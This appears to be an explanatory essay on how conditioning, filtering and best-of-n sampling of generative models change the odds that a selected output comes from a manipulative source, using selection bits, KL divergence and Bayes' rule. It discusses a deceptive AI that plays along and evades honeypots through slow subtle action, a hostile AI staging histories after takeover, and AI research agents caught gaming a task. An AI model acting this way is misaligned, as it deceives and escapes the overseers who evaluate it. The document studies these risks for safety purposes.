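# How selecting for good outputs from a generative model changes the odds of a manipulative source

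## Asking a generative model for a good outcome

A generative model is a computer program that defines a probability distribution over outputs, such as texts or images, and can draw samples from it. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are generative models of text. Given the start of a document, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Multiplying the probabilities of a text's tokens gives the probability of the whole text, and sampling means picking a text at random with those probabilities. The base distribution is the model's distribution before anyone imposes a requirement on the output.

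Most of the base distribution is ordinary, and people usually want something better, such as a correct proof or a sound piece of research. They get it by imposing a condition, which is a requirement that the output, or the world it describes, must meet. This selection also changes the odds of which source produced the accepted output. If honest authors seldom meet the condition, while an author who writes to influence the reader meets it easily, a reader who insists on the condition may get mostly the second author's work.

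### Three ways to select

The most common way to impose a condition is a prompt, text that the user fixes in advance and the model continues. Prompting discards every text that starts differently and rescales the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to one. A few words can make a large difference. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 only a title promising a full solution to the AI alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers intend. The model began its continuation with a statement that no single solution exists. When they put "ARC Technical Report", which refers to a research group, in front of the title, the model wrote an introduction to a report described as presenting a full solution.

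The longer prompt made a different kind of document likely, but it may not have made a real solution any more likely. Hubinger and colleagues note that a user can condition on something observable, such as a paper with a confident title and admiring reviews, but not on the paper being right.

A filter works at the other end. The user draws an output, applies a test, throws the output away if it fails and draws again until one passes. Filters can impose conditions that no opening words could express, for example that a text contains a legal game of chess. If P(C) is the share of the base distribution that meets condition C, then any output x that passes the filter has the new probability

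P(x | C) = P(x) / P(C)

and any output that fails has probability zero. All passing outputs grow by the same factor, so their odds relative to one another stay as they were. The cost is in draws: if one output in a thousand passes, the user needs a thousand draws on average.

Best-of-n sampling limits the number of draws to n. The user scores each output and keeps the top one. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) describes it as a widely used method for language models, with scores from a reward model, a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. The chosen output doesn't have to reach a fixed score, but its score tends to be higher when n is larger. A high-scoring answer may still not be a good one. In an experiment in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026), the score kept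 rising with n, while accuracy rose and then fell. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) warns that choosing the top-scoring response can make matters worse if the reward model is flawed.

Hubinger and colleagues also count fine-tuning, in which developers adjust a trained model towards outputs they want, as a way of conditioning the model's original distribution.

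### Hidden causes and the three Alices

A hidden cause is a fact that explains a text but that the reader does not see, such as who wrote it or why. A good predictor of text has to take hidden causes into account, since a physicist and a crank continue the same opening paragraph differently. Conditioning therefore changes what we should infer about the past as well as the future. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, if we learn that someone will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, we should conclude that the treasure was already there yesterday.

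Some AI developers still hold versions of this view. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe language models as predictive models that have learned to simulate many characters, and prompting as conditioning that makes a helpful character's replies the most probable. They are unsure how complete this account is.

*Conditioning Generative Models* (Jermyn, 2022) describes a case that shows why the hidden causes of good outputs matter. A user prompts a powerful language model with the words of "Alice", who introduces herself as the world's best alignment researcher and offers to answer questions. The user tests her on a benchmark, a fixed set of research tasks, and she does well. At least three different characters could have earned that same score. Aligned Alice is as able and helpful as she says. Deceptive Alice wants to turn the world into paperclips and is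 playing along until she can. Confused Alice is an overconfident human who happened to do well on the benchmark.

Bayes' rule is the arithmetic for telling them apart, and it is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence under one cause ÷ probability of the evidence under the other)

In an invented example, Confused Alice is four times as likely as Aligned Alice before any further test. The user then asks for the proof of a hard theorem, which Aligned Alice always finds and Confused Alice finds one time in eight. If the model gives a correct proof, the odds of Confused Alice against Aligned Alice become 4 × 1/8, or 1 to 2, so Aligned Alice is now twice as likely.

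The same evidence can be measured in bits. Each bit halves the probability, so three bits correspond to a probability of one in eight, ten bits to roughly one in a thousand, and twenty bits to roughly one in a million. The proof provides three bits of evidence against Confused Alice.

The proof is no evidence against Deceptive Alice. She can prove the theorem as reliably as Aligned Alice can, so the likelihood ratio is one and the odds between the two don't change. But her share of the total grows because Confused Alice becomes less likely. Suppose the starting weights are 40 for Confused Alice, 10 for Aligned Alice and 1 for Deceptive Alice. After the proof, the weights are 5, 10 and 1. Aligned Alice's chance rises from about 20% to about 63%, and Deceptive Alice's rises from about 2% to about 6%.

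Jermyn proposed larger tests of ability. In one prompt, Alice is credited with proofs of 132 theorems. In another, she is credited with solving 47 open problems, with the solutions confirmed by three machine proof checkers and seven human researchers. Jermyn noticed that the user no longer sees the proofs in the second prompt. An Alice who had taken over the world described there could have fooled or corrupted all the checkers. Asking her for some of the proofs and checking them independently would help.

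To expose Deceptive Alice, Jermyn suggested honeypots, which are prompts describing a world where a hostile AI does best by revealing itself. In one, a country's leaders have promised control of their military hardware to any superhuman AI that helps destroy an enemy. Alice would reveal her hostility by accepting. But she could also resolve in advance to act only in ways too slow and subtle for anyone to notice, and Jermyn saw no solution to this. This seems to have been the main reason Jermyn preferred having the model predict human researchers.

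### A textbook from a safer world

Jermyn called the plan "Patient Research". The prompt describes a history in which humanity bans research on machine learning capabilities in the year 2000, treats all but the simplest computer chips as controlled substances and spends 2% of its economic output on alignment. The arrangement is still in place in the year 4000, when researchers publish a textbook on how to align a superhuman AI. Others spend another century verifying it. The prompt ends where the textbook should begin, and the model writes the textbook.

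Treutlein (2022), in *Training goals for large language models*, proposed using a language model to help write alignment research and credited the main idea to Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds. Jose (2022), in *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, credited the strategy to Janus, a pseudonymous writer. The strategy was attractive partly for safety reasons. An AI that pursues a goal looks for the best way to reach it, however strange, whereas a predictive model ranks outcomes by how likely they are. In Jose's example, a predictive model asked for a lot of paperclips produces a story about somebody going to a shop to buy them.

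Two thousand years of well-run global research is an unlikely history, so a model may satisfy the request with a different, likelier one. A commenter on Jermyn's post suggested that the most common world matching such an odd description might be one where a deceptive AI has already taken over and is staging events so that people elsewhere will simulate it. The reply was that a language model bases its predictions on its training data, and that nobody had shown why staged events should be more probable than humans doing something unusual.

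By late July 2022, Jermyn had accepted a version of this worry. *Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions* (2022) considers a prompt in which, next year, somebody produces what looks like a perfect solution to alignment. Human researchers probably couldn't do that, but a deceptive AI that had taken over could easily fake it, so the prompt makes the predicted world more likely to contain such an AI. Jermyn therefore suggested milder prompts, such as asking what an online forum for alignment research would contain in five years.

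Lucassen and Hubinger (2022), in *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, turned this into a calculation. They distinguish "natural" worlds, which have no manipulative AI, from worlds that contain one. They assume that the manipulative AI knows people elsewhere query models for research, can anticipate their requests, and can arrange events to match with a probability close to one. If a request would come true in a natural world only with probability x, then conditioning on it multiplies the odds of manipulation by about 1/x. They also assume that reading the manipulative AI's output is enough to lose everything. These are worst-case assumptions, and the result depends heavily on the first.

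Lucassen and Hubinger argue that an AI in a predicted world might fake a thousand years of research because this would take it little effort and might bring it influence in the world where somebody reads the result. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a full solution to alignment within a year is also far-fetched, so a good predictor has to weigh how unlikely each one is. The training data doesn't have to include examples of such an AI, as long as the model gives some probability to one existing.

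They also give an example from chess. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game almost certainly came from exceptional human players, but by 2022 a strong enough game almost certainly came from a machine. Asking for a better game therefore changes the probable author. A chess-playing machine is harmless, though, and the example doesn't show that an AI author is likely to be manipulative. That depends on the kinds of AI the model predicts.

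Some readers doubted the whole scheme. One commenter on Jermyn's post thought the idea of language models as oracles that could simulate entire worlds was science fiction, and pointed to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins without simulating how they fold. Another, on Treutlein's post, observed that the internet already contains plenty of writing by people pretending to write from the future, so a prompt for a future textbook would most likely produce more of that. Treutlein agreed that prompting alone probably would not produce the textbook. Hubinger and colleagues guessed that the models of the time mostly wrote as if in the present, whatever date the prompt gave.

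### The same question in 2026

Laboratories now get alignment research from AI more directly, by having AI agents do it and keeping the results that pass their checks. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of its model Claude looked for better ways to train a strong model using a weaker one as its teacher. The copies scored 0.97 and two human researchers scored 0.23, on a scale where 0 is the weak teacher's performance and 1 is the strong model's best possible performance. Anthropic also caught some of the agents gaming the task and disqualified those entries.

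In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) let Claude agents propose training methods for reducing faults such as deception and flattery in small models. Benchmarks scored the methods, automated monitors screened the code and a leaderboard ranked the remaining methods. The best method for each fault was selected from roughly 150, and that selection alone biases its score upwards, as the researchers acknowledge.

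We now know that an AI wrote the research, but not whether it was trying to solve the problem or trying to pass review. Selection can mislead even if no AI intends to deceive. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that optimising research for human approval leaves behind the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch. The paper treats deliberate sabotage as a separate danger and sets it aside.

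The 2022 puzzle remains unsolved for that danger. A laboratory that keeps one result in a thousand is selecting strongly, and may be selecting partly for skill at passing the test. It is still unclear how much evidence that much selection gives about the source, and whether another way of selecting would be as useful with less loss of safety.

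## Measuring selection in bits

If a condition C has probability P(C) in the base distribution, its selection bits are

k = −log₂ P(C)

If one output in a thousand passes a test, the test applies 9.97 bits of selection. Each additional bit doubles the average number of outputs a filter must draw to find one that passes.

When a user applies several tests, their bits add up, provided each test's pass rate is measured among the outputs that passed the earlier tests. Suppose one proof in a hundred passes a first checker, and nine in ten of those pass a second. The first checker contributes 6.64 bits and the second only 0.15, even if the second alone would have rejected most of the original proofs.

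A prompt can apply much more selection than a filter. Its selection bits are the sum of −log₂ of its tokens' probabilities, so a 100-token prompt averaging three bits per token has 300 bits. To match that, a filter would need more draws than there are atoms in the observable universe. Most of those 300 bits specify the prompt's exact wording, though, and have little to do with how good the continuation will be.

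### Bits as a distance from the base distribution

The KL divergence measures how far a new distribution Q has moved from an old one P:

KL(Q ‖ P) = Σ Q(x) log₂ [Q(x) / P(x)]

For each output x, the ratio Q(x)/P(x) is how many times more likely x has become. The formula averages the logarithm of that ratio, weighted by the new probabilities. The result is zero if the probabilities have not changed and positive otherwise.

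A filter multiplies the probability of every output that passes by 1/P(C). The KL divergence of the filtered distribution from the base distribution is the average base-2 logarithm of this factor over the outputs that pass. Since the factor is the same for all of them, the divergence is exactly −log₂ P(C), which is k.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a filter that keeps drawing until an output reaches a set score. It also shows how to estimate the divergence without knowing the pass rate. If M is the number of draws up to and including the first success, the estimate is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(M−1). On average, this sum equals the KL divergence in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If the fourth draw is the first to pass, the estimate is 1.83 nats, or 2.64 bits. For a rare condition, the standard deviation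 of a single estimate is about 1.85 bits, so it takes the average of around a hundred runs to bring the error down to 0.2 bits.

A filter also moves the distribution as little as possible. For any distribution Q whose outputs all meet C,

KL(Q ‖ P) = KL(Q ‖ P(· | C)) + k

and the first term on the right can't be negative. A developer who trains a model until every output meets C has moved it by at least k bits. The move is larger if the training also favours some passing outputs over others.

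### The most that selection can do for a hidden cause

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hidden cause H after selection:

P(H | C) = P(H) × P(C | H) / P(C)

P(C | H) is a probability, so it is at most one. It follows that

P(H | C) ≤ P(H) / P(C) = 2ᵏ × P(H)

This means that k bits of selection can multiply the probability of any hidden cause by at most 2ᵏ. The increase reaches this limit only when the cause guarantees the condition. The argument holds for any H, so the same limit applies to an honest expert, a manipulative AI or a copying error. The safety guarantee for quantilizers relies on a similar argument about expected costs.

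The cap also gives the minimum selection needed to make a rare cause likely. Raising a cause's probability from one in a million to one half takes at least 18.9 bits. A user who believes that manipulative sources are that rare, and who selects with only five bits, can be sure that they produce at most 32 in a million of the selected outputs, however good they are at passing the test.

The cap is only as reliable as the prior probability used to calculate it, and it stops being informative quite early. Once 2ᵏ × P(H) reaches one, the cap rules nothing out, because no probability can exceed one. For a cause with a prior of one in a thousand, this happens at about ten bits. For the 300-bit prompt, the cap puts no useful limit on the probability of any cause that anyone would worry about.

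The cap also applies to probabilities and not to odds. Let M be a manipulative source with prior probability 0.001 that always meets the condition, and let N be a natural source that meets it one time in a thousand. Then

P(C) = 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.001 = 0.001999

which is 8.97 bits. The probability of M rises from 0.001 to 0.50025, about 500 times, which is exactly what the cap allows. The odds of M against N rise from 1 to 999 to slightly better than even, which is a factor of 1,000. A reader who works in odds and uses 1/P(C) as the limit will underestimate the change by half.

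### How many bits change the cause

Selection can favour outputs from a different cause, or it can favour the lucky outputs of the same one. Taking logarithms in Bayes' rule separates the two. For any single cause h that remains possible after selection,

−log₂ P(C) = log₂ [P(h | C) / P(h)] − log₂ P(C | h)

The first term on the right is the change in the probability of h, in bits. The second is the luck that an output from h needed in order to meet the condition. Averaging both sides over the causes, with their probabilities after selection as weights, gives

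−log₂ P(C) = KL(P(H | C) ‖ P(H)) + average over H given C of −log₂ P(C | H)

For the two sources above, the account looks like this:

| Source | Probability before | Chance of meeting C | Probability after | Bits of change | Bits of luck | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 0.001 | 1 | 0.500 | 8.97 | 0 | 8.97 |
| Natural | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.500 | −1.00 | 9.97 | 8.97 |
| Weighted average | | | | 3.99 | 4.98 | 8.97 |

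The manipulative source always passes, so an accepted output from it needed no luck. An accepted output from the natural source needed 9.97 bits of luck. Selection also made the natural source half as likely as before, which accounts for the −1. On average, 3.99 bits went to changing the cause and 4.98 to luck within a cause.

Users often want the cause to change. In another invented case, one proof in a hundred comes from an expert, whose proofs pass a checker half the time, and the rest come from beginners, whose proofs pass one time in a thousand. Keeping only proofs that pass applies 7.38 bits of selection. Most of this, 4.90 bits, goes to changing who wrote the proof, and the expert's share rises from 1% to 83%.

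A small average can also hide a large increase in the probability of the manipulative source. Suppose that source has a prior of one in a million instead of one in a thousand, and everything else in the table stays the same. Selection now takes 9.96 bits, of which only 0.0085, on average, go to changing the cause. Almost all accepted outputs are lucky natural ones, but the probability of the manipulative source has gone up by a factor of 999, to about one in a thousand. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm one manipulative output can do, which the split doesn't include.

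### Best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling has no fixed pass rate, but it can't make any output more than n times as likely. An output can win only if it appears among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times its chance on a single draw. If each draw has its own hidden cause, the same limit applies to causes, because the winner can come from a manipulative source only if at least one draw did.

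Beirami and colleagues give the exact probabilities for the case where no two outputs have the same score. Let b be the chance that a single draw scores no higher than output y, and let a be the chance that it scores strictly lower. Then y wins if all n draws score no higher than y and at least one of them is y itself, which has probability

bⁿ − aⁿ

The base probability of y is b − a. When every output is very improbable, a and b are nearly equal, and selection makes y about n × bⁿ⁻¹ times as likely. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, work through a continuous example in which this ratio is exact.

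With n = 1,000, only the top 0.7% of outputs become more likely. The best output becomes 1,000 times as likely, and one that beats 99.9% of the base distribution becomes 368 times as likely. One that beats only 99% becomes 23 times less likely, because a thousand draws almost always include something better.

Averaging the logarithm of the ratio gives a formula for the KL divergence:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n nats

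The first term is the logarithm of the largest possible ratio. The second accounts for the winner not always being at the very top. For n = 1,000, the formula gives 5.91 nats, or 8.52 bits, compared with 9.97 bits for a filter that passes one output in a thousand. Best-of-1,000 selects less strictly than the filter because the best of a thousand draws falls outside the top thousandth about 37% of the time.

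Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula, which several earlier papers treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. More draws make the better output almost certain, but its probability can at most double, so the true divergence never exceeds one bit, whereas the formula gives 8.52 bits at n = 1,000.

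The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to produce the same output twice in n draws. If no output has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ nats. For a thousand draws, the error is at most 0.01 nats if no output has a probability above about five in a billion. Most long texts should easily meet that condition, but short answers often won't. When Beirami and colleagues tested the formula on Google's Gemma 9B model, it was already quite inaccurate at around 20 draws for prompts such as a question about the capital of France.

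The same paper compares best-of-n with a filter by win rate, the chance that the selected output scores higher than an ordinary one, with ties counting half. A filter that passes the top 10% has a win rate of 95% and a divergence of 3.32 bits from the original model. By the formulas for improbable outputs, best-of-19 has the same win rate and a divergence of only 2.88 bits. Beirami and colleagues take a small divergence as a sign that the model keeps its original abilities. Best-of-19 is therefore the better choice on that measure, although it needs 19 draws, compared with an average of ten for the filter.

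Best-of-19 can raise the probability of a hidden cause, such as a manipulative source, more than the filter does, even though its KL divergence is smaller. The filter makes no output more than ten times as likely, whereas best-of-19 can make the top outputs almost 19 times as likely. A manipulative source that writes to score well may produce those top outputs. If the source is rare and its outputs always rank first, best-of-19 raises its probability nearly twice as much as the filter does.

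The difference between an average and a cap matters even more in training. Developers often use reinforcement learning to raise a model's expected score while keeping its KL divergence from the original model below a limit. Balasundaram and Rameshwar prove that this gives almost the same distribution as best-of-n, in the sense that the divergence between the two, divided by the length of the output, goes to zero as outputs get longer. They assume that each token depends on a limited stretch of earlier text, that the score is a sum of local scores, and that the number of draws grows exponentially with the length.

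But a limit on KL divergence doesn't by itself cap the factor by which any one output or cause can become more likely. One bit of divergence is enough to raise a source's probability from one in a million to nearly 7%, if the whole change goes into that source. A filter with one bit of selection could raise it to two in a million at most. For a filter, the KL divergence equals the logarithm of the cap, but this isn't true of other methods.

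### Optimization measured in bits

*Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) counts selection in bits to measure how strongly a mind, or any other process, steers the world towards what it prefers. The method is to rank all possible outcomes by preference, find the share that are at least as good as the one that happened, and take −log₂ of that share. If the outcome was in the best millionth, the process exerted about 20 bits of optimization. In the notation used here, C is the condition "at least as good as the outcome that happened".

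Yudkowsky connected the measure to Bayesian reasoning. More bits mean the outcome would be more surprising if nothing had been optimizing for it, so a highly optimized outcome is strong evidence of an optimizer.

One reader of Yudkowsky's post objected that this uses only half of Bayes' rule, and compared the mistake to a common misuse of p-values. We also need to know how probable the outcome is if there is an optimizer. Suppose we know that any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits. An outcome of exactly ten bits is then evidence against an optimizer, even though it would happen by chance only once in 1,024 tries. The objection is correct, and it applies equally to selected outputs, because we can't infer P(C | M) from P(C) alone.

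Yudkowsky also considers how we can know that no mind wanted the exact random-looking string that thirty coin flips produced. In the post, he answers that a hypothesis about a mind has to make the whole description of events shorter. Describing a preference for one particular string of thirty flips takes about thirty bits, as many as the string itself, so it saves nothing. A preference for "all heads" is much shorter to describe. Even then, Yudkowsky points out, we don't need wishes to explain a coin that always lands heads if we can simply say that it always lands heads.

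The measure also depends on what counts as unoptimized. Another reader compared the task of outputting ten million identical bits with that of outputting ten million bits that play as a nice-sounding song. Only two strings satisfy the first task, so it takes 9,999,999 bits of optimization when measured against all possible strings. The song takes fewer bits because many more strings would work, yet it seems much harder to write. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy because people immediately see a short program for it, and that someone trying random strings would find it harder than the song.

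Selection bits measure how unusual an output is under a particular generative model's base distribution, so the same text can take more bits to select from one model than from another. For example, a model that tends to repeat itself may give a long run of zeros a fairly high probability, in which case selecting for one takes few bits.

### How many bits imitation can supply

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, used the same count to argue that imitating humans can provide only a limited number of bits. He thought the best of the simple proposals was to predict the future work of alignment researchers, because good predictions should be about as useful as the work itself. This proposal has a problem when the model predicts that the researchers will fail.

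Suppose the model assigns a 1-in-32 probability to humanity surviving the arrival of very capable AI. Conditioning on survival then requires five bits of selection. This calculation uses the model's estimate rather than the user's because the model's probabilities determine what it writes. With only five bits of selection, successful research may still be among the more likely explanations of survival.

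At 20 bits the chance of survival is about one in a million, and many strange events are at least that probable. A nuclear war or an asteroid might end AI development before anybody built a dangerous system. Wentworth also mentions aliens and time travel. If successful research has a probability of one in a million in the model's distribution, and a catastrophe that stops AI has a probability of one in a hundred thousand, then ten out of every eleven surviving worlds had the catastrophe. Hardly any of the worlds that had a catastrophe contain the decades of peaceful research that the user wanted to read about. The user hoped to select lucky outcomes of ordinary research, but has mostly selected a different cause of survival.

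This argument holds even without a manipulative source, as long as some cause explains survival better than research does, and it gets stronger as the model's forecast gets worse. Wentworth recommended starting with requests for research from the near future and improving humanity's chances mostly by other means. The argument is a good one against one very demanding condition, that humanity survives against long odds. Wentworth's broader claim, that the number of bits shows how far a model has to go beyond its training data, is harder to defend.

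Jermyn replied that a world can be unlikely without taking much optimization to bring about. A prompt could list the weather for a hundred days, with rain on 14 August, sun on the 15th, rain on the 16th and so on. If rain and sun are equally likely each day, the list comes to 100 bits, far more than Wentworth's 20. But every possible hundred-day record is just as improbable, and one of them has to happen. The record is equally likely in a world with honest researchers and a world with a hostile AI, unless the AI controls the weather. All 100 bits come from luck within each world, so they don't change the odds between the two.

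Jermyn also described a more useful version, in which the prompt could specify weather that keeps certain voters at home in important districts, so that politicians who favour strict regulation of AI win their elections. Each day's weather would be plausible on its own, and the resulting world would be less likely to contain a hostile AI. Jermyn conceded that a model might notice the convenient pattern and conclude that a powerful AI was arranging the weather. Whether the prompt helps depends on which effect is larger, and that can't be determined from the number of bits.

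A reply to Jermyn described the opposite case. You walk into a room and find ten coins on a table, all showing heads. Ten tossed coins would all land heads once in 1,024 tries, but nobody would attribute this to chance, because someone arranging the coins could make the pattern as probable as they like.

A pattern with more bits can be weaker evidence that somebody arranged the coins, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an arranger, who would choose all heads half the time and otherwise pick one of the other 1,023 patterns at random. The overall probability of all heads is then about 0.6%, or 7.4 bits, and seeing it raises the chance of an arranger from 1% to 84%. A particular jumbled pattern is less probable, at about 0.1%, or 10.0 bits, but seeing it lowers the chance of an arranger to 0.5%. The number of bits limits how much a pattern can raise the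 chance of an arranger, but whether the pattern raises or lowers that chance, and by how much, depends on how probable it is under each cause.

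## Why an unlikely good outcome points to a manipulative source

*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* assumes that a manipulative AI would meet the user's condition almost every time. If so, a good outcome is stronger evidence of a manipulative AI the less likely that outcome is in a natural world.

### The premises

The argument needs five premises:

1. The model treats the prompt as an observation and weighs the possible explanations for it.
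2. The model gives some probability to a world that contains a manipulative AI.
3. Such an AI wants people elsewhere to have a model predict its world, and to read the result.
4. It can foresee the condition those people will impose, and it can arrange events to meet that condition with a probability close to one.
5. A natural world meets the condition only with some lower probability, c.

The update factor, by which the condition multiplies the odds of manipulation, is the fourth probability divided by the fifth, or 1/c.

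Hubinger and colleagues give an example of how a model might weigh explanations. A model is given the information that Evan Hubinger has moved out of the San Francisco Bay Area. If it has little other information about him, it may infer that he moved back home to be near family. If it also has the information that he grew up in the Bay Area, that explanation fails, and an earthquake becomes more plausible. A strange explanation becomes more probable whenever the ordinary ones don't fit. Experiments are needed to determine whether real language models make inferences this way.

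The second premise is easy to satisfy, since a good predictor should rarely rule anything out completely. Hubinger and colleagues think the probability of a hostile AI could be substantial by the time anyone has a powerful enough model, if only because nobody knows for certain what other laboratories have built. They also argue that requests for surprisingly good research raise this probability above its prior, so models would start predicting the outputs of hostile AIs before any exist.

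The third premise is the oddest, because an AI that has already taken over its world seems to have little to gain from influencing readers in another. Lucassen and Hubinger mention three possible motives. The AI may suspect that it exists only in a simulation, in which case the reader is its only way to affect the outside world. It may believe in evidential cooperation in large worlds, the idea that agents who reason alike can benefit one another even if they never interact. Or it may reason as some people do about counterfactual mugging. In that thought experiment, a reliable predictor tosses a coin and asks you for money if it lands tails, but would have paid you far more on heads if it predicted that you would pay on tails. An AI that would pay on tails would also spend resources in its own world to gain influence in a world where it never came to exist.

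The argument doesn't require every hostile AI to fake the research, but it does depend on what proportion would. Suppose the model assigns a 1% probability to a hostile AI existing, and one in ten such AIs would fake the research. The other nine hardly ever produce what the user asked for, so conditioning on that output mostly rules them out. The relevant prior is then 0.1%, the probability that a hostile AI exists and would fake the research.

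### The break-even point

Let n be the prior probability of a natural source, so that 1 − n is the prior probability of a manipulative one. A natural source meets the condition with probability c and a manipulative one always does. Bayes' rule gives

P(natural | C) = nc / (nc + 1 − n)

The two sources are equally likely when nc = 1 − n, which means

c = (1 − n)/n

The right-hand side is the prior odds of manipulation. Once c falls below those odds, the output is more likely to be manipulative than not.

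Suppose the prior odds are 1 to 999, so n = 0.999. The table shows what happens as the user asks for less and less likely outcomes.

| Chance that a natural source meets C | Update factor | Chance that the source is manipulative | Selection bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 1.0% | 3.31 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 9.1% | 6.51 |
| 1 in 999 | 999 | 50% | 8.97 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 90.9% | 9.83 |
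| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 9.96 |

The risk is small for modest requests, then rises from 9% to 91% as c falls by a factor of a hundred. The selection bits level off at about ten because the manipulative source always meets the condition, which keeps the overall pass rate from falling below that source's prior of one in a thousand. A user with a filter would need 909 draws on average in the fourth row and 999 in the fifth, so the user could hardly tell from the number of draws alone that nearly all the natural successes had disappeared.

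The overall probability of a condition is therefore a poor warning sign. Hubinger and colleagues advise against conditioning on anything less probable than the model's baseline probability that a malign superintelligence already exists. That advice makes sense only if "probable" means probable in natural worlds, because in the worst case they consider, the overall probability never drops below the baseline.

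A user who misjudges the model's own probabilities can make a much riskier request than intended. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, the user conditions on a nuclear war because it would delay AI development. The user may think such a war fairly likely, while the model assigns it an extremely low probability based on what it has learned about international politics. For future events, the user could check the model's estimates beforehand. Hubinger and colleagues expect this to be much harder for events in an alternative present.

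The risk grows with the length of the history that the model predicts, because a hostile AI could also appear during that history. If the chance of this were 0.1% a year, an invented figure, it would be about 1% over ten years and 63% over a thousand. For a request for a thousand years of ordinary history, n would then start at 0.37 or less, before the user had asked for anything unusual to happen.

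### Asking about a plan or carrying it out

A person with a promising plan can carry it out, or they can condition a model on the plan having worked and copy the solution from the text it produces. Lucassen and Hubinger compare these two options, assuming that the person's own world is natural, that a natural output always contains a usable solution, and that reading a manipulative output is fatal.

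Carrying out the plan then succeeds with probability c. Asking succeeds whenever the source is natural, so it is the better choice if

nc / (nc + 1 − n) > c

Dividing by c and rearranging gives a simple rule:

c < 2 − 1/n

With n = 0.9, asking is better for any plan with less than an 89% chance of working. For example, a plan with a 20% chance succeeds 64% of the time if the person asks about it. With n = 0.6, asking is better only for plans with less than a one-in-three chance. When n is 0.5 or less, the right-hand side is zero or negative, so asking is never better.

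Asking helps because conditioning discards the natural worlds where the plan failed, but it keeps all the manipulative worlds. If manipulative worlds make up half of all worlds at the start, they outweigh what the person gains by avoiding failures. Lucassen and Hubinger guessed in 2022 that n was high and most plans were poor, which favours asking.

The break-even point is therefore not the point at which a user should stop. With prior odds of 1 to 999 and a plan that works one time in 999, half of the outputs are manipulative. Someone whose only alternative is to carry out that plan should still ask, since a 50% chance of success is far better than 0.1%. Lucassen and Hubinger give a lower limit that allows for any alternative. If the alternative succeeds with probability s, asking can be worthwhile only if

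c > (prior odds of manipulation) × s/(1 − s)

If the prior odds of a manipulative source are 1 to 999, an alternative with a 90% chance of success is a better bet than any condition with a natural probability below about 1 in 111. If the alternative has a 10% chance, the limit falls to about 1 in 9,000. Lucassen and Hubinger warn that using a condition close to the limit would take extraordinary confidence in one's forecasts.

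The comparison can reverse for two reasons. First, c is the plan's real chance of success when a person carries it out, but the model's estimate of that chance when the person asks. Suppose n is 0.9 and the real chance is 20%, but the model estimates 1%. Asking then succeeds only 8% of the time, so carrying out the plan is better. Second, an ordinary failure may leave time to try something else. If there is a 60% chance of solving the problem another way after the plan fails, carrying it out gives a total chance of 68%, slightly better than the 64% from asking.

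Some plans are also useful to carry out but not to ask a model about, or the reverse. Asking a model about a campaign that passed a good law doesn't pass the law, because the model can only return text. Conversely, Lucassen and Hubinger point out that a plan may be worth asking about even if it would leave nobody able to put the solution into practice, because the person asking only needs someone in the predicted world to write the solution down.

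### How well can the manipulator foresee the condition?

A commenter on Lucassen and Hubinger's post was struck by how much depends on the fourth premise. If the AI has to guess what people will ask for, it meets the condition with some probability m that may be far below one. The update factor is then m/c, and the chance of a natural source becomes

P(natural | C) = nc / (nc + (1 − n)m)

The break-even value of c is proportional to m. With prior odds of 1 to 999 and m = 0.1, manipulation becomes the more likely explanation once c falls below about 1 in 10,000. Meeting the condition is evidence against manipulation if m is smaller than c, and is not evidence either way if the two are equal. Hubinger and colleagues agree that imperfect foresight lowers the limit on safe conditions.

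It also changes the rule for plans, which becomes c < 1 − m(1 − n)/n. When n is one half, asking is never better if the manipulator foresees everything (m = 1), but if m is 0.1, asking is better for every plan with less than a 90% chance of working.

The probability m can't be high for every request. A world has only one history, so an AI can arrange for governments to ban AI chips in 2030 or to leave them legal, but not both. If conditions exclude one another, the AI's chances of meeting them add up to at most one. To meet the user's chosen condition almost every time, the AI has to know which one the user will choose. The commenter suggested making the choice harder to predict by picking at random from several useful conditions.

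The premise is much more believable for the gist of a prompt than for its exact words. The exact wording, like Jermyn's hundred days of weather, is about equally improbable under both sources, so it cancels out. That leaves the gist, which an AI might foresee and which, unfortunately, also makes the output useful. For example, an AI might foresee that people will want a proven solution to the alignment problem, endorsed by experts.

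### Did an AI stage it, or did people do something odd?

A small c isn't enough to make manipulation likely, because the prior probability of a staged history may be even smaller. In the comments on *Conditioning Generative Models*, a dispute over staged events depended on which of the two was smaller. The example was a world where nobody is allowed to simulate researchers, perhaps because a powerful religion distrusts computers. One commenter, who feared a staged world, argued that if today's world rarely leads to a given future, more of that future's probability must come from worlds with a different past.

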